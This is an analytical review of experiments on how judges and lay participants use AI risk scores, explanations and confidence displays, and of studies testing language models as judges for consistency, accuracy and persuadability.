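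The judge-first group forecast better than people with no risk score, and more than two-thirds of that improvement was present in their first estimates, before they saw the score for the case in hand. These estimates improved over the 40 cases, which suggests that the group had learned to forecast from earlier scores. A judge's first view is therefore not fully independent of the machine once she has used it for a while. Learning from the machine is useful if it is accurate, but she could also learn its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment that tested whether people who classified tissue samples with a biased AI would repeat its mistakes when they later worked without it.

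Judge-first order also reduced a racial disparity. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the share of the distance from the unaided estimate to the score that a person moved. Someone who goes from 40 to 50 per cent after seeing a score of 60 has moved half the distance. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, people who saw it at once moved 0.50 of the way for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Judge-first order cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of the change may come from the method, because Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own first estimate in the judge-first condition and from other people's average unaided estimate in the other conditions. But the disparity also shrank on a simpler measure that avoids this problem, the person's estimate minus the score. On average, this difference was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants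 than for white ones when people saw the score at once, and 0.6 points higher in judge-first order.

It did not teach people when to trust the machine. In every condition of the bail task, participants failed to rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), participants always made their own judgement before seeing advice. The 103 American participants, most of whom had served on a jury, predicted whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. They then saw a program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants, and answered again. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent.

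This figure understates the influence of the advice, because participants already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases and had no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23 per cent. The other 50 changes went against the program. Accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, a gain of about 72 predictions. Roughly 230 of the 390 changes must therefore have corrected an error and 160 must have created one, which is only slightly better than chance.

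Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that people responded more to advice that a defendant would not reoffend, with 8.45 per cent switching after such advice and 5.7 per cent after the opposite advice. But participants had many more chances to switch after the first kind of advice, because they disagreed with 1,149 predictions that a defendant would not reoffend and only 309 predictions that one would. When they disagreed with the program, they were no less likely to switch to its answer if it predicted reoffending. According to the published counts, at least 26 per cent of those disagreements ended in a switch, compared with at most 23 per cent when it predicted no reoffending.

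Agudo and colleagues suggest that people resisted this program partly because its advice came late. The experiment cannot show that, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. The repeated reminder of the 68 per cent accuracy rate might explain the resistance equally well.

### Making people commit first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

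When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once and 49 per cent for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all questions, it made no reliable difference. The 27 per cent is an average over all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. A compulsory wait might therefore have worked as well as committing to an answer first, although other researchers often cite this experiment in support of committing first.

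All these results predate 2025, and none involved advice written by a language model. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the closest recent test. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The recommendations were fixed texts that Yan had drafted with GPT-4 and revised, and half contained a deliberate error in fluent professional prose. Both groups gave a first and a final answer, so Yan could compare their final answers directly.

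When the advice was misleading, the judge-first group had 1.9 times the odds of a right final answer and 60 per cent lower odds of copying the bad recommendation completely. These results for the final judgement are more encouraging than those of Agudo's experiments. This may be because the teachers had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, which gave them something to compare with the recommendation. If so, a judge should note her grounds as well as the outcome before reading a draft ruling. Lawyers complain that drafts predispose judges, and noting only "allow" or "dismiss" might offer little protection against this.

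With good advice, the odds of a right answer were 18 per cent lower in the judge-first group, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 40 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher. This possible loss matters because most advice from a decent system is right. Suppose advice-first users are right 40 per cent of the time with bad advice and 80 per cent with good advice. Yan's estimates would then imply 56 and 77 per cent for judge-first users, who would be right more often overall if more than about one recommendation in six was bad.

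Committing first could cause such a loss by making people stubborn. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise beliefs after AI recommendations, notes that people still give some weight to their own first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. Overconfidence can distort that assessment and also lead people to give it too much weight.

But people can be selective about when they follow advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In their last experiment, participants saw the AI's advice only after making a first decision, and only if the advice contradicted it. Participants abandoned 59 per cent of their wrong answers when correct advice contradicted them, but only 16 per cent of their right answers when wrong advice did. In McLaughlin and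 Spiess's terms, κ was about 3.7. Even so, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice from the start.

The photographs remained available, so people could look again and often see their mistake. A judge can also go back and check for a miscounted deadline or an overlooked precedent, but can't check a forecast that a defendant will abscond in the same way. An alert after the decision should therefore work better for errors the judge can check than for risk scores.

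### Professionals under time pressure

Trained professionals also give up right answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. The advice improved their performance overall, but they replaced a correct first assessment with a wrong one after inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since people rarely repeat such an estimate exactly after two weeks.

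In each round, the experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also led the experts to give more weight to the AI's number, which they already weighted almost as heavily as their own earlier estimate. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's number.

Judges in bail hearings that last a few minutes are under comparable pressure, but they often have to choose between two orders, whereas an estimated cell percentage can be slightly wrong. Moving a judge's estimate of risk a little closer to the machine's would not change the order in a clear case but could reverse it in a close one.

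### Letting someone else settle disagreements

Agudo and colleagues found that participants made poor use of the machine's rating even after judging for themselves, so they propose that a third party decide when human and machine disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports tests of a similar design, in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person chooses between them if they differ. This design beat ordinary AI advice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, it also beat advice with explanations, except when people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip.

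Suppose two judges and a machine each choose correctly between two possible orders in 70 per cent of cases, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first judge and the machine will agree on the right order in 49 and disagree in 42. If the second judge decides the cases where they disagree, she will get about 29 right, so the court will reach the right order in about 78 cases. If both judges were guessing, the court would be right in only 60 and would do better to follow the machine, which is right in 70.

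The gain depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to the risk score's. If both rely on the same criminal record, they will often make the same mistake, and because they agree, the case will not go to a second judge. In this example, the court also has to find a second judge for 42 per cent of its cases.

With a language model assistant, independence also requires that the model not see the judge's view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns a system that invites doctors to enter their own assessment before it analyses a case. As the title indicates, what they enter can steer the system toward accurate or harmful recommendations. Similarly, if a judge types "I am minded to refuse bail" and asks for a second opinion, the assistant could simply repeat her view.

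### From volunteers to judges

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned sitting judges to see a machine's advice before or after making their own decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend the use of lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience, local attitudes and familiarity with such tools. These differences would be a serious problem if we compared judges in two different courts, but they are a weak reason to avoid experiments on judges, because random assignment within a large enough group balances them.

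Results from lay people are probably a better guide to the direction of the effects on judges than to their size. Earlier experiments on sentencing found that judges are also subject to anchoring, so the order of advice probably affects them. But training and habit could make the effects smaller, as experience did for the pathologists.

The invented or abridged cases may bias the results either way. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, experiments simplify the information that judges face. Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts as the risk tool, plus race and gender, so they had little information to add. A judge at a hearing learns much more, and forming a view before seeing the score might help her use what she has learned. The bail experiments may therefore understate the value of judging first. Agudo's experiment may overstate it, because its cases had an obvious answer, and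 a first judgement is most worth protecting in such cases. In a finely balanced case, the judge's first view might be no better than the machine's, so she would gain less by holding on to it.

The participants also had little at stake. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to simulate higher stakes by offering money to groups of 20. Paying people to be accurate did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge defers because overruling the machine is risky for her. Asking for her judgement before showing the advice would do little to reduce that risk. A judge who privately favours release can record that view, see a "detain" recommendation and still detain, because any blame will be for her final order. If others can read her first entry, it might even expose her to more blame by showing that she changed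 her mind.

Experiments on working judges have not yet tested whether advice should come before or after the decision. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomised access to an AI assistant and training in its use among 1,559 judges in Pakistan, but did not vary this order. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasons. This suggests that courts can use training to encourage judges to decide first, without software that forces them to.

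## Experiments on explanations and confidence displays

A court can show the machine's output with a confidence display, which shows the system's confidence level or how often the system is right, or with an explanation, which gives reasons for the output. Designers hope that either will help a judge follow good advice and reject bad advice. In experiments, confidence displays have helped people do this to some extent, but explanations have often made people agree with the machine whether or not it was right. Neither has reliably made decisions more accurate. Few of the participants were lawyers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to law.

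### One risk, eight displays

Daniel Hale, an invented defendant, has a pending charge and one missed court date, and has just started a new job. A tool that has a record of the charge and the missed date, but not of the job, estimates a 30 per cent chance that he will miss court. A court could show this forecast in at least eight ways.

| Display | What the judge sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
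| Probability | "30% chance of missing court" | How much evidence supports the figure |
| Verbal grade | "Moderate risk" | The number, and who chose the cut-offs |
| Stated error rate | "This tool is right for 68% of defendants" | Whether Hale is an easy or a hard case |
| Factor weights | Starting point 15%, missed date +10, pending charge +5 | The new job |
| Highlighted text | The police report, with some phrases in colour | Why those phrases matter |
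| Similar cases | Ten past defendants, of whom three missed court | How the software chose the ten |
| Bias warning | "This tool overstates risk for Black defendants" | Whether it does so for Hale |
| Best case for each outcome | One argument for release and one for detention | Which argument is stronger |

The probability comes from the records of past defendants. It is well calibrated if about 30 of every 100 people who get this figure miss court. To turn it into a grade, someone has to choose cut-offs, so Hale could be "moderate" in one county and "high" in another.

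Confidence is easy to confuse with risk. If the tool has to predict yes or no, it will predict with 70 per cent confidence that Hale will appear, which is the same forecast as a 30 per cent risk of missing court. Neither figure shows how reliable the forecast is. If few past defendants resembled Hale, the data might only narrow his risk to between 15 and 50 per cent, and none of the eight displays would show this.

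A points table like the Public Safety Assessment is made up of its factor weights. For more complex models, designers have to estimate the weights, often with a method called Shapley values. Suppose the model gives 15 per cent to someone with neither of Hale's recorded problems, 24 per cent to someone with only the missed date, 19 per cent to someone with only the pending charge, and 30 per cent to someone with both. The missed date adds 9 points if we count it before the charge and 11 if we count it afterwards, so its weight is the average, 10. The charge adds 4 or 6 points, so its weight is 5. The two weights add up to the full 15-point rise from 15 to 30 per cent.

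Designers can choose which words to highlight in a similar way. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that delete or mask each word and measure how much the output changes, and others that fit a simple model to imitate the complex one on similar cases. Designers can produce the best case for each outcome more easily, because a language model can argue for either result on request. This also means that a good argument for detaining Hale is weak evidence that he should be detained.

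### Showing how sure the machine is

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers gave their own answer and then chose whether to use a model's prediction instead. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. When this figure was high, they used the model's prediction more often than workers who did not see the figure. Workers who did not see it relied on the model to about the same extent whether its confidence was high or low.

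Yet the display did not reliably make final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers also struggled with the cases in which the model's confidence was low, so doubting its answer did not lead them to a better one. Whether a judge would do better than a tool in such cases would depend on what else she knows. If the tool is right in 55 per cent of its low-confidence cases, a judge who would be right in half of them does worse by relying on herself, however well she understands the confidence display. She would do better if hearing about new jobs and hospital stays raised her accuracy to 65 per cent. The experiment had only nine workers in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

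A larger experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had better results. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, which need no legal knowledge. Each group had about 100 people. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence correctly judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementarity.

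The confidence figures were informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI misjudged seven of the 25 it was less sure of and one of the other 25. But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from displaying the confidence figures. Participants also learned after each question whether they had been right, which bail judges often never find out.

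Fregosi (2025) reports in *How to Explain in XAI?* that well-calibrated confidence scores improved people's decisions, while misleading ones led them to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. A bail court can check calibration only among the defendants it released, so the scores judges see could be misleading for the kinds of people it usually detains.

### Reasons that persuade

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether explanations added anything to the confidence display. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it gave a short argument that a person had written. Neither kind of explanation reliably made people more accurate. On the beer reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time with highlights and 89 per cent without. Highlights chosen by a person rather than an algorithm did no better.

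These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and mislead them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people judged the AI's mistakes about 5 per cent more accurately with the explanation. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who can already spot the AI's errors on their own.

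Zhang and colleagues had no more success with a chart of factor weights, though they tested it on only nine people. The chart did not lead them to rely more on the model when it was more likely to be right. One reason may be that the weights looked sensible whether or not the model was likely to be right, with marital status often the main reason for predicting a high income. Participants could have worked out the model's confidence by adding the positive and negative weights, which nearly cancel out when confidence is low, but few people would think to do this.

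An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose during the task. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would have done far better by copying its answers. But the published statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants, and an earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), found no sign that explanations increased confidence.

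In an experiment closer to a judge's work, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked people to estimate jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. Human-like explanations increased trust in the accurate model only. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a persuasive style does not make people trust a bad tool more. But judges would more often need to spot a single bad recommendation from a good tool, which is probably harder than recognising a bad tool over 20 cases.

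The style of an explanation could also make decisions less consistent. In Okoso, Yang and Baba's *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using an AI's risk score and written reasons. The effect of changing the tone of the reasons depended on the reader's attributes, so the same reasons could sway some judges but not others.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. They can still do better with AI than without it, as they did in Green and Chen's bail task. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, combinations are more promising in tasks where people outperform the AI,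 so their promise in court depends largely on whether judges outperform it.

### Warning judges about bias

A different kind of explanation describes how the machine might be unfair. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested one on 48 members of the American public, half Black and half white. The participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from Florida criminal records. The researchers repeated each criminal history for candidates of different races and sexes, so that neither race nor sex could help predict reoffending.

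Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. A line on the chart showed the overall bias, and bars showed how much each factor contributed to it. In a working system, designers could calculate the bars by shuffling one factor's values at a time among the cases and measuring how much the bias changed. Daish and colleagues simulated the recommendations instead of using a working system. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts were filled in with random numbers.

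| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Right decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap that chance alone would produce | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
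| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. Compared with unaided decisions, the gaps between groups shrank reliably on seven of their ten measures. But the number of decisions also changed, and this alone could explain most of the improvement. With four Black and four white candidates, an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 in each group, luck evens out and the gap is usually smaller. The chance row in the table gives the average gap for such a person, and its fall closely follows the fall in the observed gaps.

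Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They ignored the direction of each person's gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out, but this also stopped chance differences from cancelling out. Comparing equal numbers of decisions in each condition would show whether any real reduction in bias remains.

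Daish and colleagues also found that parole denials became more accurate. The share that went to people who did reoffend rose from 45.3 per cent without help to 62.8 per cent with the chart. The lower figure is puzzling because half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants made the right decision 60 per cent of the time, more than half of all their denials must have been right. The study averaged participants' individual scores, and those who rarely denied parole may have distorted the result.

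The chart had little effect on how far people followed the machine. Agreement with the recommendations was 2.2 points lower with the chart, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people's confidence did not change reliably either. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about half of them. Participants agreed with more than half, so they gave some weight to recommendations that were worthless.

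Because the charts were random, they could not help anyone identify the wrong recommendations. A warning about which defendants a real tool tends to misjudge might help, provided judges understood it. These participants correctly identified the amount of bias on the chart only 65 per cent of the time and its direction only 60 per cent.

### Arguing for both outcomes

If a one-sided explanation persuades people too easily, the system could argue for both outcomes. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting the evidence for the AI's two most likely answers. In one version, the second argument appeared only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The display seems to have helped them recognise doubtful answers but not find better ones.

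Fregosi describes a similar design called the Judicial protocol, named after the way judges hear competing arguments. In a medical pilot, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays and recorded a diagnosis. They then saw two heat maps, one supporting a diagnosis of fracture and one opposing it, and could change their answer. Accuracy did not fall, and it improved among the more experienced clinicians. But the pilot had no comparison group that looked at the X-rays twice without the heat maps or received an ordinary recommendation, so the second look could have produced the gain.

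In court, the prosecution and defence already argue for opposite outcomes, so machine-generated arguments for each side might add little where both have good lawyers. Two arguments of equal length could also mislead the judge by making Hale's case look evenly balanced, when by the tool's estimate he is more than twice as likely to appear as to miss court. The judge would need to see the probability as well, and she might then treat it as a recommendation.

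### Highlighted words in legal documents

Two experiments tested highlighting with people trained in law. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) asked 206 American law students to read three legal complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, and answer questions about them. All the students had a machine-written summary, and half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Every second, the researchers recorded which lines were on screen.

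The highlights did not change how students divided their time among the parts of a document. In one of the three complaints, a fraud case, students with highlights moved through the text more uniformly. Nielsen and colleagues take the unchanged reading times as some reassurance that highlights need not lead lawyers to give up their own judgement. This is limited evidence, because two people can spend equal time on a paragraph and draw different conclusions from it. Nielsen and colleagues also review earlier studies, with mixed results. In one, highlights made legal professionals faster and more trusting of a summary, while in another they did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy.

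Highlights are also useful only if they show what the model relied on. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Sun distinguishes both from utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do their task. Researchers can test faithfulness by removing text and running the model again. If the model gives a result a probability of 90 per cent from the full document, 80 per cent from the highlighted words alone, and 40 per cent from everything else, the highlighted words account for much of its prediction.

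*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports tests of this kind on a model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The better of two extraction methods scored 0.61 when the model was given only the extracted words and 0.78 when it was given everything else. Randomly chosen words scored 0.25 and 0.45. A legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven cases, the better method's extracts neither supported that finding nor gave enough information to reach it. The same was true of the other method's extracts in nine cases.

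Many of the extracts were broken fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". The expert read them without the surrounding text, which a judge would normally have, and the model was of an older type that cannot write its own reasons. One expert's opinion is also an uncertain standard. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which examined the same court's cases, found enough disagreement among legal experts about which words were relevant to warrant studying the sources of that disagreement.

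Even so, a fragment that makes no legal sense can be useful, because it shows the reader that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. If a language model rewrote the fragments as fluent legal prose, the judge would lose this warning and the prediction would be no better. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an essay on risk scores in American courts, raises the same concern about explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful.

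### Catching errors and contesting them

An explanation probably helps a judge catch some kinds of error more than others. Suppose Hale's factor list shows a missed court date, and his lawyer has a letter proving that he was in hospital that day. The list shows the judge roughly how much the mistake matters. She can also see that the tool has not counted his new job. But if the tool gives pending charges too much weight, the entry "+5" will look as reasonable as the correct number would.

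The experiments above mostly tested whether people could recognise a wrong answer from the reasons given for it, and people usually could not. None of them planted a false entry in a defendant's record and measured whether a list of factors helped people find it. There is therefore little evidence that explanations let judges catch flaws in a model, and the idea that they let judges catch mistakes in its data is plausible but untested. A court could test this second idea in a training exercise by planting false entries and showing the factor list to a random half of its judges.

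Explanations could discourage judges from looking for errors. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues that a short rationale such as "prior arrests" gives a judge who follows a high score an easy defence, while a judge who departs from it has to justify herself. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the explanation would raise the penalty for going against the machine. This is a hypothesis about courts, and a test would have to compare how judges respond to the same score with and without an explanation.

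Defenders of explanations reply that explanations also serve litigants. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that litigants cannot contest an output if they do not know what produced it. Hale knows where he was on the day he missed court, and he has more reason to check the record than a judge with 20 other cases. A successful challenge may also expose a fault that affects many other defendants. On some of the theories the paper discusses, the chance to object matters even if the outcome stays the same, because it treats the litigant as someone the court owes an answer. The judge's duty to give reasons may not provide that chance, since her reasons need not reveal how the score affected her decision.

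The disappointing experiments don't refute this reply, because they measured the decisions of people using AI, not the success of appeals. But the reply requires explanations that are specific to the case, faithful to how the system reached its result, and available early enough to check. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of cases, describes how it works only in general terms, which would not help a litigant show that one prediction is wrong. A specific but unfaithful explanation might be worse, since Hale's lawyer could spend the hearing attacking a factor that barely affected the score. Lawyers in Dane County had only minutes to check the printout.

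A points table meets the need for a specific and faithful explanation fairly easily, because the calculation itself supplies the reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe a trade-off with more complex models, since simpler ones are easier to explain faithfully but sometimes less accurate. They note that a strict requirement to use interpretable models could rule out language models in legal proceedings.

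## Language models tested as judges

Some researchers test language models without a human judge, giving a model the facts of a case and asking it to rule. What a court can learn from these tests depends on the role it intends for the model. In a determinative role, which some AI arbitrators already come close to, the model's decisions have to be good enough to stand. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) accordingly makes the case for machine judges depend on whether they prove more accurate than human ones. In an advisory role, a model can be less accurate than the judge and still help her, provided it makes different mistakes. If both tend to misread the same statute, the model's agreement will reassure her without correcting the mistake.

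### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known test reuses an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016. They asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal, based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as the model did.

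The evidence about the judges is thin because only about eight of them saw each of the four versions of the case. If 16 judges rule on a decision that follows precedent and 15 on one that doesn't, the shares who uphold it have to differ by about 35 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The judges could therefore have given precedent a fair amount of weight without the experiment detecting it. The evidence about the model is stronger because researchers can question it as often as they like.

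Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither attempt worked. Their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, adds that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

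Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compares rules with standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, for example by always applying the law of the state where an accident happened. A standard requires the court to use judgement, for example in deciding which state has the closest connection to the dispute. In the test case, a passenger was hurt while getting a lift from a friend, and the court had to decide which of two states' laws applied. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

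Tossing a coin between the two states would give the right answer about half the time. Some of the judges' departures from the law were plain mistakes. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions factual and legal errors. But Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, and they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Federal judges also have law clerks who normally prepare this kind of technical analysis. The result still supports the advisory role, because the model was reliable on a question that judges often got wrong.

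### Sentences close to the average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and each model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they treat the average as a minimal benchmark. They argue that a model that does better on this benchmark is closer to any plausible correct answer.

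A model can be closer than judges typically are to the judges' average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 6 years differs from it by only 2, so it beats the judges on this benchmark. But if the right sentence is 10 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by only 2.8 on average.

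The argument does hold for a model that imposes exactly 8 years. Whatever the right sentence is, such a model can't be further from it than the judges are on average. But it would reproduce any harshness or leniency that the judges share, and the benchmark cannot detect such an error. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study using real criminal cases, has a similar limitation. It found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and the courts', but a model that added two years to every sentence the courts gave would correlate perfectly.

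The smaller spread is also hard to interpret because it compares 123 different judges with repeated answers from one model, which are more like one judge sentencing the same offender many times. Still, a defendant could fairly compare a court of many judges with a court where one model decides every case. How consistently the model would treat defendants depends on whether it gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated and when the case is reworded or rearranged. If courts use different models, it also depends on whether those models agree.

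### Repeating the same prompt

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge on the panel had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into a summary of the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not recognise the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then gave each summary to three late-2024 models 20 times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable.

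| Model | Questions with mixed answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument. A judge who reads one such answer therefore cannot tell from its quality that the next run might favour the other party.

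The middle column overstates the problem litigants would face, because a question counts as mixed if even one answer in 20 differs from the rest. A model that gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time will still give at least one different answer in 20 runs about 64 per cent of the time. The questions were also designed to be hard. There is no comparable figure for human judges, and one would be difficult to get because a judge who sees the same case 20 times will remember it. The sentencing pilot found high consistency across runs and between models, so instability may be worst where the legal arguments are evenly matched.

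The models agreed with the court at a rate close to chance. This is less damning than it sounds, because the judges themselves disagreed in every case. Two of the three sided with the outcome by definition, so the judges' own rate of agreement with it was 67 per cent. The models' agreement with one another is more worrying. If the errors of GPT-4o and Claude had been unrelated, the two would have agreed about half the time, but they agreed 79 per cent of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads to similar answers. If training is the cause, a judge who gets the same answer from three models has much less than three independent opinions.

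*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) has newer data, although its models forecast rulings rather than making them. The study tested four 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance. A model that always predicts the more common outcome can look accurate, as a risk tool can when reoffending is rare.

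### Better advocates and swapped places

Judges normally hear arguments from both parties, and a good judge should be open to persuasion without always siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models against this standard, using 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty set-ups then acted as judges and decided about 1,200 contests each. These set-ups included some of the advocate models, and often the same model at different levels of reasoning. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half its contests if only the merits of the case counted.

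The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in these contests. In another test, they had each model rule without any arguments and then gave it one argument for the side it had rejected.

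| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Changed ruling when the order was swapped | Changed ruling after one opposing argument | Same, when also shown its own first ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (first figure) and 3.1 Pro (the rest) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
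| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

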